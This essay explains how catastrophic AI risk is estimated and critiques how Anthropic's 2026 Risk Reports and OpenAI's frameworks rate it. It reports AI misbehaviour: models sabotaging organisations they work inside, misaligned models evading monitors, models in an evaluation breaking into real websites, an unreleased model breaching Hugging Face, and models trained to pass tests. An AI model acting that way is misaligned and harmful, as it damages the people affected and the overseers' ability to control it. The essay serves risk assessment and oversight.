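# Estimating the Likelihood and Severity of Catastrophic AI Risks

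## The parts of a risk estimate

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause harm on a very large scale or help people cause it. Researchers and developers mostly have in mind terrorist groups building biological or chemical weapons with a model's help, AI-assisted attacks on critical computer systems, and AI systems escaping human control. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable unless mitigated (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Some developers now publish judgements of how large these risks are, often in words such as "very low".

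Engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters for decades, above all in nuclear power, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that authors each explain what they mean by the word. There are now two official definitions. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. A safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines it more narrowly as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is the relevant sense for catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the safety standard priority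 for advanced AI because that standard's purpose is to protect people.

### Three questions

The most widely used way of taking a risk apart comes from two consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a person who asks about a risk is asking three things. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, how bad are the consequences? Each full answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*. In Kaplan's later illustration the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the damage is $100,000, two injuries, some pollution and an embarrassed company. The risk is the whole list of such rows:

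R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The list of scenarios gives more information than any single figure taken from it. Suppose an assessor finds three scenarios for the coming year, of which at most one can happen: 10 deaths with a probability of 1%, 1,000 deaths with 0.1%, and 100,000 deaths with 0.01%. Adding the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, gives a 0.01% chance of at least 100,000 deaths, a 0.11% chance of at least 1,000, and a 1.11% chance of at least 10. Kaplan and Garrick call the graph of these points a risk curve. An assessor who reports only "about 1%" gives the left-hand end of the curve and omits the deadlier outcomes that most people worry about.

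No list of scenarios can include everything. Critics distrusted the Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents, because of the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this objection and propose an extra row, "other", with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far. This evidence is useful for a technology with a long and stable record. It is weaker for AI because the record is short and the systems change from year to year, so the probability of "other" could still be fairly large even if no such scenario has occurred.

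### What "1%" can mean

People use "probability" for two ideas, which Kaplan and Garrick call frequency and probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A probability is a degree of confidence, and it can apply to something that will happen once or never. To define the scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be no higher than 632. It makes sense to have the same confidence that a horse will win a race or that a mission to Mars will succeed, even though neither event will be repeated.

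The difference matters in practice. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a safety filter fails at 1%. If this is a frequency, one attempt in a hundred gets through, and an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. But if the developer is 99% confident that the filter always works and sees a 1% chance that it always fails, the same attacker has a 1% chance of success, however often he tries. Kaplan and Garrick's full definition of risk covers both ideas by assigning a probability to each possible frequency. An assessor can then state, for example, 90% confidence that the filter fails less than once in 500 attempts.

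Even a clear probability is useless until its author says what it covers. IEC 31010 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's companion to ISO 31000 on risk assessment techniques. Its current edition, which Malaysia adopted as *MS IEC 31010:2021* (Standards Malaysia, 2021), contains the example of a 5% chance that a supplier fails to deliver. That could mean 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects, and the period is not specified. In a second example, the probability is 1% over two months and 3% over six.

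A "1% chance of an AI catastrophe" has the same gaps:

- *The period.* A chance of 1% a year, if it stays constant, comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century.
- *The set of systems.* If one model carries a 1% chance and twenty models carry it independently, the chance that at least one of them causes the event is about 18%. Real models share training methods and weaknesses, so independence is a generous assumption, and the true combined figure could lie well below 18%, with a greater danger that several fail together.
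- *The outcome.* An attempted attack, an attack that kills ten people and an attack that kills a million are three events with three probabilities.

The word "likelihood" does not close these gaps, because ISO deliberately uses it for any chance of something happening, whether measured or guessed, and whether expressed in words or figures.

### Expected harm

The most common way to summarize a list of scenarios in one number is to multiply each scenario's probability by its damage and add up the products. The result is the expected harm. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives euros per year as an example of its unit. Because expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, two very different risks can have the same expected harm.

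| | Frequent accident | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any one year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one event in a century | over 99.9% | about 0.1% |

A country can expect the frequent accident roughly ten times a century, with a thousand deaths in total. The rare catastrophe causes no deaths in 999 centuries out of 1,000 and kills a million people in the remaining one, usually all at once. Kaplan and Garrick therefore call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk and prefer "probability and consequence". Standards Malaysia's text also cautions that simply multiplying probability by consequence hides the difference between rare disasters and frequent mishaps.

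An accident that kills a hundred people once in ten years and a catastrophe that kills a million once in 100,000 years both have an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, but there are decent reasons to fear the catastrophe more. A country that loses a hundred people still has its hospitals and government, and its engineers can find and repair the fault before the next accident. After a million deaths, much of that capacity may be gone, and if the disaster is large enough, there is no chance to apply what was learned. The catastrophe estimate is also harder to trust. Twenty years of records are enough to check whether an accident happens about once in ten years, but no records can distinguish a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 years from one that happens once in 1,000. If the rate is once in 1,000 years, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year instead of 10.

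Safety assessors' standard way to keep the two separate is to plot the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of people each one kills (N). A regulator can then draw a limit on the diagram. Suppose the regulator decides that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. If an accident with 100 deaths once every ten years is exactly at the limit, one with a million deaths may happen at most once in a billion years, so the rare catastrophe in the table is ten thousand times too frequent.

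Whether the limit should be that steep is a question of values. Someone who counts every life equally can object that a government will, on average, save fewer people with the same money if it spends more to prevent a death in a catastrophe than a death in an ordinary accident. This objection is serious, at least when the probabilities are well founded and society would recover either way. Standards Malaysia's text permits giving extra weight to severe consequences but advises doing so with care.

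### Absolute and marginal risk

Forecasters also have to specify whether they are estimating the total risk or the part that one company adds. Suppose ten companies offer models that can help with attacks on power grids, and the chance of at least one successful attack on a national grid next year is 2%. This total is the absolute risk. If one company withdrew its model, most of the attackers would switch to a competitor's, so the chance would fall only to 1.9%. The company's marginal risk, the amount it adds to the total, is therefore 0.1 percentage points.

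All ten companies may be able to report the same 0.1 truthfully. Yet if all ten withdrew together, the chance might drop to 0.5%. That is a fall of 1.5 points, while the ten marginal figures add up to only 1. Each company's share looks small because the other nine are there to take its place. To get round this, an assessor can use absolute risk in a hypothetical sense and ask what the risk would be if the whole industry behaved as this developer does. If the company has weaker safeguards than its rivals, the answer might be 4%, with its marginal risk still at 0.1 points. (When Kaplan and Garrick write of "absolute risk" they mean something else, a risk independent of what any observer knows, and they doubt that it exists.)

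Marginal risk depends heavily on the base case used for comparison. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with appropriate base cases. A model that adds a good deal to what a person can do with a search engine may add very little to what the same person can do with last year's best model. If the base case is the best earlier model, every release by any company makes the next release look safer.

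### Words, scores and quantities

ISO lets an organisation analyse risk qualitatively, quantitatively or with a mixture of the two. The first edition of IEC 31010, available as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), has the plainest definitions. A qualitative estimate rates the consequence, the probability and the resulting risk using levels such as "high", "medium" and "low". A semi-quantitative estimate rates consequence and probability on numerical scales and combines them with a formula. A quantitative estimate gives actual values in stated units.

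The same judgement can take all three forms. An assessor might write "unlikely, but catastrophic", or rate likelihood 2 out of 5 and severity 5 out of 5 for an overall score of 10, or estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an event that kills between 10,000 and a million people. Most published ratings of AI risk take the first form. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the British government's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid, as an example of the second.

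Scores look more exact than they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the current edition of IEC 31010 generally rules out arithmetic on scales that only rank things. Ratings in words, such as "low", can't be added either, because a sum requires quantities in consistent units.

The sources disagree about whether developers should publish numbers. Kaplan and Garrick argue that probability is meant for situations where data are lacking, since a person who knows little can express this with a wide spread of values. Touzet and colleagues also want at least some quantification of AI risk, partly because numbers allow an assessor to attach a degree of confidence, though they warn that readers give figures more weight than they deserve. The standards leave more room for words. Under the 2011 text, a ranking by specialists can still be effective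 where data are missing, provided that the assessors explain every term and record the basis of their criteria. The current edition also includes cases, such as systemic problems, in which people can identify a source of risk but cannot validly quantify it. On either view, a rating of "low" is inadequate without a definition.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Kaplan and Garrick separate a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk it creates. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a large risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. A model's capabilities are a hazard in this sense, and developers have built most of their safety rules around them.

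A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. Suppose a developer requires stricter filters and better protection against theft for any model that can guide a novice through producing a known pathogen. Testers can find out whether a new model has this ability, and if it does, the requirement applies even if no one has estimated the risk. A risk threshold is a limit on likelihood and severity together, for example no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an event that kills over 1,000 people. To compare the model with this limit, someone has to estimate how many people would try to make and release the pathogen, how many would fail at the steps where the model doesn't help, how often the filters would stop them, and how many people a successful release would kill.

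For this reason, Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and object when developers treat them as its result. Risk can also change without any change in capability, because the same model is more dangerous when it has ten times as many users or after a thief has copied it. The case for capability thresholds is that they are usable now. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they add that risk estimates for rare and novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a regulator needs a specific cutoff. The Seoul commitments allow companies to define their thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, so a company can apparently meet them without estimating a probability.

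### What makes a rating checkable

Outsiders cannot test the claim that "the risk of catastrophic misuse is very low", because nobody can tell what would make it false. A testable version might be: with current safeguards in place, the probability that someone uses any of this company's models in a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people during 2027 is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, and about half of that risk would remain if the company withdrew its models. This version specifies the scenario, outcome, period, set of systems, safeguards and point of comparison, and the range shows how uncertain the assessor is. A developer who prefers words can still use "very low" if the rating appears alongside the written criteria for that level and the adjacent ones.

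The reader also needs the grounds for the estimate. Standards Malaysia's 2011 text suggests that a risk assessment include the criteria and their justification, the assumptions, the data and their sources, and an analysis of which inputs would change the result most. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. Real experts seldom do, but the idea provides a way to test an estimate without waiting for a disaster. The developer can give a competent outsider the evidence and see whether she arrives close to the published figure. Some of that evidence will be too dangerous to publish, such as a record of exactly where a model helped with a weapon. The developer then has to show it to the outsider in confidence or ask everyone to take the estimate on trust.

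## How Anthropic's risk reports rate catastrophic risk

The most detailed public ratings of catastrophic AI risk come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It published a pilot report on one generation of models in 2025, and since February 2026 it has issued Risk Reports about its activities as a whole. The second is 186 pages long. The argument about each threat ends in a short rating, such as "very low but not negligible", and these ratings are hard to interpret.

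### What the policy requires

The duty to publish comes from Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose third version took effect in February 2026. Under the previous version, the company promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise because it believed that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a requirement for the company to explain its reasoning publicly.

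Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly released model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence about the models and their safeguards, then analyse the absolute risk that remains. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

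Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If Anthropic finds that the risk across the industry is high and defends its decision to continue partly by pointing to its own small marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. If the marginal argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report too.

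These rules do not prescribe a scale, a probability or a time period. In its history of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) says that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Under the IEC definitions in the previous section, however, the overall ratings are qualitative because they contain no values in stated units.

### The four ratings of February 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers four threats. It focuses mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

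| Threat | What could happen | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or gives AI systems with dangerous goals the means to do great harm | Very low |
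| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain such weapons with a model's help | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Just below its version of this table, Anthropic writes that risks are "low" for each of the four threats, though the table uses "low" as the rating for only one of them. The company then concludes that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test". Such a test weighs one quantity against another, and it is hard to see how a reader could repeat it when one of them is given only as "low". Anthropic also commits to discussing both marginal and absolute risk for every threat, but the table has only one rating for each.

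Anthropic gave its highest rating to the threat of novel weapons, even though it thought its model was least useful for that threat. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help either a well-resourced team or a novice produce such a weapon. The rating presumably reflects the size of the possible harm and how little anyone knows about it, because Anthropic calls this threat "inherently uncertain".

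In the sabotage section, Anthropic includes entries called "potential magnitude of impact" and "likelihood of impact". The likelihood entry describes two hypothetical situations. Anthropic considers serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output. It considers serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, with the exact likelihood depending on the models' goals and on how well people monitor them.

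Opus 4.6 was somewhere between the two situations. Anthropic described it as capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that take a specialist hours, and used it both with and without human operators. Comparing the two situations helps outsiders see which changes would raise the risk, but not by how much. Anthropic rates the current model's risk only later, in the overall assessment, as "very low but not negligible".

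### "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning

Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", to refer to the most severe harms advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It covers statutory definitions, which have specific thresholds, in separate compliance documents.

There is a reasonable case for this, since laws differ and a company that wants to think about the end of civilization may not want a legislature's cutoff to decide what it studies. The drawback is that nobody can tell where the category begins. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model in an attack that kills 5,000 people. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but it doesn't obviously threaten human existence or destabilize global systems. If the definition excludes it, the risk of catastrophe could be "very low"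 even if the risk of such attacks is fairly high.

Anthropic gives a firmer standard for novel weapons, but that standard has changed. The February report defines the threat as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the July version of the policy requires consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 would meet only the July standard, so readers comparing ratings from before and after the change need to check that they concern the same outcome.

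### A 50% rise from an unstated baseline

The magnitude entry for sabotage has a more basic gap. Sabotage inside an AI company would usually do its worst damage indirectly, for example by corrupting safety research that later decisions depend on. Anthropic therefore measures the magnitude of sabotage by how much it raises the likelihood of some later catastrophe. It prioritizes sabotage that could cause "a very large increase" in that likelihood, and a footnote gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe".

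The 50% has no stated baseline. The table below shows what it would mean for a catastrophe that kills a billion people, a death toll chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of catastrophe without sabotage | Chance with sabotage | Increase | Additional expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5 percentage points | 50 million |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 5 million |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.05 points | 500,000 |

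Well-informed people could disagree about the right row, and the same phrase covers harms that differ by a factor of a hundred.

In a second footnote, Anthropic adds that a 50% increase implies an expected harm about half as large as that of the catastrophes. This is correct only if the sabotage takes place. If catastrophe has probability *p* and harm *H*, the sabotage raises expected harm from *pH* to 1.5*pH*, an increase of 0.5*pH*. For an assessor who thinks such sabotage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected added harm is 0.0005*pH*. The footnote is about severity, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of the risk.

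One advantage of a proportion is that people can agree on it even when they disagree about the baseline risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can agree that sabotage would increase the risk by half, and so deserves attention alongside the direct threats. The baseline hardly matters for deciding what to study first, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

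### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) often enough for outsiders to compare the wording over time. In the first report, the 2025 pilot, it found several ways Claude Opus 4 could carry out sabotage, each with low absolute risk, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It used the same phrase for the more capable Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether the risk had stayed the same or had changed too little to need a new phrase.

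In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected customers. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Although its faults were rarer, they could do more damage because Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6 and worked with more autonomy. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors created significant risks with this model, but it wrote that the same standard of work would be insufficient for stronger ones.

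Anthropic's second full report, the *Risk Report* (2026) for August, came out in the middle of that month and raised the rating for misalignment to "low". Under the policy's timetable, the next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

Readers should be wary of drawing a line through these ratings, because their subject changed along the way:

- *Mistakes.* The February definition of sabotage includes harm that a model causes inadvertently, and Anthropic mentions innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April and August assessments leave out honest mistakes.
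- *Models.* The February and August reports are about all the company's relevant models. The April update is about one, and Anthropic disregards external use because so few customers had access.
- *Outcomes.* In February the concern is with later "catastrophic" outcomes. In April the phrase is "significantly harmful" outcomes, which sounds wider, although the footnote about a 50% increase in global catastrophe stays in place.

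Anthropic also changed the likelihood entry. For models that work with little oversight, it wrote in February that serious harm would be "highly plausible". In an otherwise similar passage in April, it wrote that the likelihood would be "higher".

### The August formula

The April update already had a simple structure. For a model to do harm it must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed, so Anthropic assessed the two separately, one from evidence about the model's behaviour and the other from evidence about monitoring and security. The August report has a fuller version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out at length. It defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. For the ordinary cases, in which nobody has deliberately made the model misbehave, the definition comes to this:

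Risk = Σ (probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not mitigated)

The sum runs over three classes of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is any kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models probably have. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in a broad range of situations. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic supports its judgements with eight numbered claims, several of which supply factors for the formula.

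| Class | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The following invented numbers show how the formula works. Known misalignment is certain and has an expected harm of 10 units, of which safeguards prevent 80%, leaving 2. Pervasive misalignment has a probability of 1% and a harm of 1,000 units, of which safeguards prevent 60%, leaving an expected harm of 4. Context-dependent misalignment has a probability of 10% and a harm of 50 units, of which safeguards prevent 80%, leaving an expected harm of 1. The total is 7 units. If another reader of the same argument takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% instead of 1%, the pervasive term rises from 4 to 20 and the total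 from 7 to 23.

None of the eight headline claims puts a limit on how much harm pervasive misalignment would do if it existed, either. The case for that row depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely, and partly on safeguards.

Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker judgments. It judges that experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that experiments with deliberately corrupted training and a review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these four pieces of evidence can strongly support the conclusion, but only if they are largely independent. Suppose the first leaves a 10% chance of misalignment, and each of the other three is three times as probable if the model is sound as it is if the model is misaligned. The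 chance then falls to about 0.4% if those three are independent, but only to about 3.6% if they share a weakness and count as one piece of evidence.

That weakness may exist, because many of the claims assume the first one, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of the others would fail if this one did. An error in the first claim would therefore increase several factors at once.

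This helps to explain why the rating went up. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic reasoned that the claims taken together put the covered risk at "very low", then rated it "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Raising the rating makes sense even for someone who finds the argument convincing. An assessor who is 95% confident in the total of 7 units, and who expects 500 units if the argument is wrong, should report about 32, roughly four-fifths of which comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. So Anthropic seems to have raised the rating because it trusted the argument less, not because it found that one of the claims was false.

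The formula's three classes leave out the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Claim 8 rates as "low". Mowshowitz adds that a total including this risk cannot be "very low", so the overall rating would have been at least "low" anyway.

Anthropic's risk reports handle uncertainty differently across assessments. In February, Anthropic reported "substantial uncertainty" alongside the risk level for novel weapons. In August, it took uncertainty into account when choosing the level for misalignment. Both methods are defensible, but a reader cannot tell from a rating of "low" which one Anthropic used.

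Anthropic changed a weapons rating for a similar reason. In August it disclosed that it had run conversations with contractors, who were giving feedback on its models, without its usual filters against biological weapons. The gap lasted eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that other unknown gaps were now more probable. It therefore retroactively changed its February rating for these weapons to "low".

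According to the same post, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the February table lists it as "very low". The blogger may have misremembered, which would be easy with such similar labels, or Anthropic may have revised the rating in between.

### Whether the rating words have definitions

Neither the February summary nor the sabotage entries define "very low", "low" or "not negligible". The August report has a definitions section, which Mowshowitz praises, but the terms he discusses, such as "pervasive" and "severe", describe kinds of misalignment, not levels of risk.

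The closest thing to a definition of Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" rating dates from the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the rating as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The word "significant" is also undefined, and it is used for both the likelihood and the size of the contribution.

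The order of the labels is mostly clear. "Very low" must be below "low", and "very low but not negligible" presumably lies between them. The April label is harder to place. It is above the rating for Opus 4.6 and still within "very low", but readers cannot tell how close it is to "low". Anthropic also gives no time period for any of the labels, so "very low" could refer to the next few months or to the whole time that the models are in use. Anthropic explains its evidence at length but omits the explanation of terms, which would take half a page, that Standards Malaysia's 2011 text calls for.

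### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the pilot. Its most critical finding concerns automated research, the only threat that Anthropic rated "very low" without qualification in February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the section does not adequately support its rating. Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had given the same reassuring answer, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. METR (2026) also published an updated version of the review, which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make and reached the same conclusion.

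This verdict concerned the argument, whose conclusion could still be true. In November METR reviewed the subject again with much better access, including a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

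The disagreement matters because the policy ties other duties to thresholds. Under Anthropic's rules, one way to cross the threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge the conclusions. Otherwise a review is optional, unless the Trust asks for one. So a company and its reviewer can agree that a risk is "low" but disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, which can determine whether the next report needs an outside review.

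Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed some wording and a point of method, but none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the same month, Mowshowitz sums up METR's position as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

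How much METR could check has varied between reviews. For its March review of a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and could also use its own measurements of how long a task the model can complete. METR's agreement is stronger evidence when it has studied the company's private data than when it has only read the company's account of them, and "METR agreed" could mean either.

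### Objections and credit

Redactions make it hard for outsiders to check METR's work. Alongside its November review, METR published a study of the pace of research at Anthropic, for which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it could help competitors. Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The policy's conflict-of-interest rules bar reviewers with a financial stake in Anthropic, but the company still decides whether to grant access.

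Mowshowitz mostly objects to the reasoning. He accepts the August formula as an "accounting identity", true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure its factors. He also rejects Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to notice it, so its safeguards are probably worse than they looked. His point about the mathematics is sound, because the third factor has to be the share of harm that safeguards would miss when misalignment has gone undetected, and that share may be much larger than under ordinary conditions.

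He is just as doubtful about concluding that something is unlikely because Anthropic has seen no sign of it. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet and in three cases broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This weakens the argument that the company would have noticed something worse.

Claim 7, that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for scenarios that nobody has listed. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and explains why it considers each one unlikely or manageable. Mowshowitz replies that these explanations are poor evidence about an unforeseen problem, because Anthropic prepared them knowing what the eight problems were. He would also have included cyberattacks among the main threats. He had argued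 earlier, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so its readers ultimately have to trust the company.

Even so, Mowshowitz had expected little from the Risk Reports and now thinks he was wrong. Anthropic disclosed errors it could have kept quiet, and he would have guessed that any such company had made mistakes at least as bad. The reports also have merits that don't depend on the rating scale. They mark redactions and cover internal models that the public cannot use. The August report has a section on how its argument could fail and a critique by Claude, which shares one of Mowshowitz's worries, that a developer who knows what its tests measure may end up training models to pass them. The April update lists observations that would change the company's assessment. When Anthropic learned in August that its February rating for non-novel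 weapons had rested on an incomplete picture of its own safeguards, it published the correction.

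## What other developers publish and what is left out

Anthropic's risk reports end in a rating, but the main public documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are safety frameworks, in which each company explains which dangers it watches for, how capable a model must be before the company acts, and who decides. Some of these companies define harm more precisely than Anthropic does, in deaths and dollars, but they publish almost nothing about its probability.

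### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the harm must be large enough, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it. The outcome must also be one that older tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

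Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle using laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

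OpenAI considers likelihood only after a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the group believed that safeguards cut the chance of an attack with thousands of victims from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 1,000, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether that would count as sufficient.

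In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The death threshold is at least forty times lower than the one in the older document, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would count as severe harm under the newer document but not under the older one.

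OpenAI also writes in the newer document that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chapter on risk assessment contains none of these figures. It has three tiers of ability for each threat, and for weapons the upper two largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it does not define. It promises to document why it accepts a risk and what could invalidate that judgement. OpenAI therefore seems to keep its estimates, and its reasons for accepting risks, in internal files.

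### The rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used milder wording, promising to "evolve" the framework and writing that it needed a broader approach. It also disclosed early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

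In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it seems not to have done so. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* and linked to the framework of April 2025. Later that month, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. These include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

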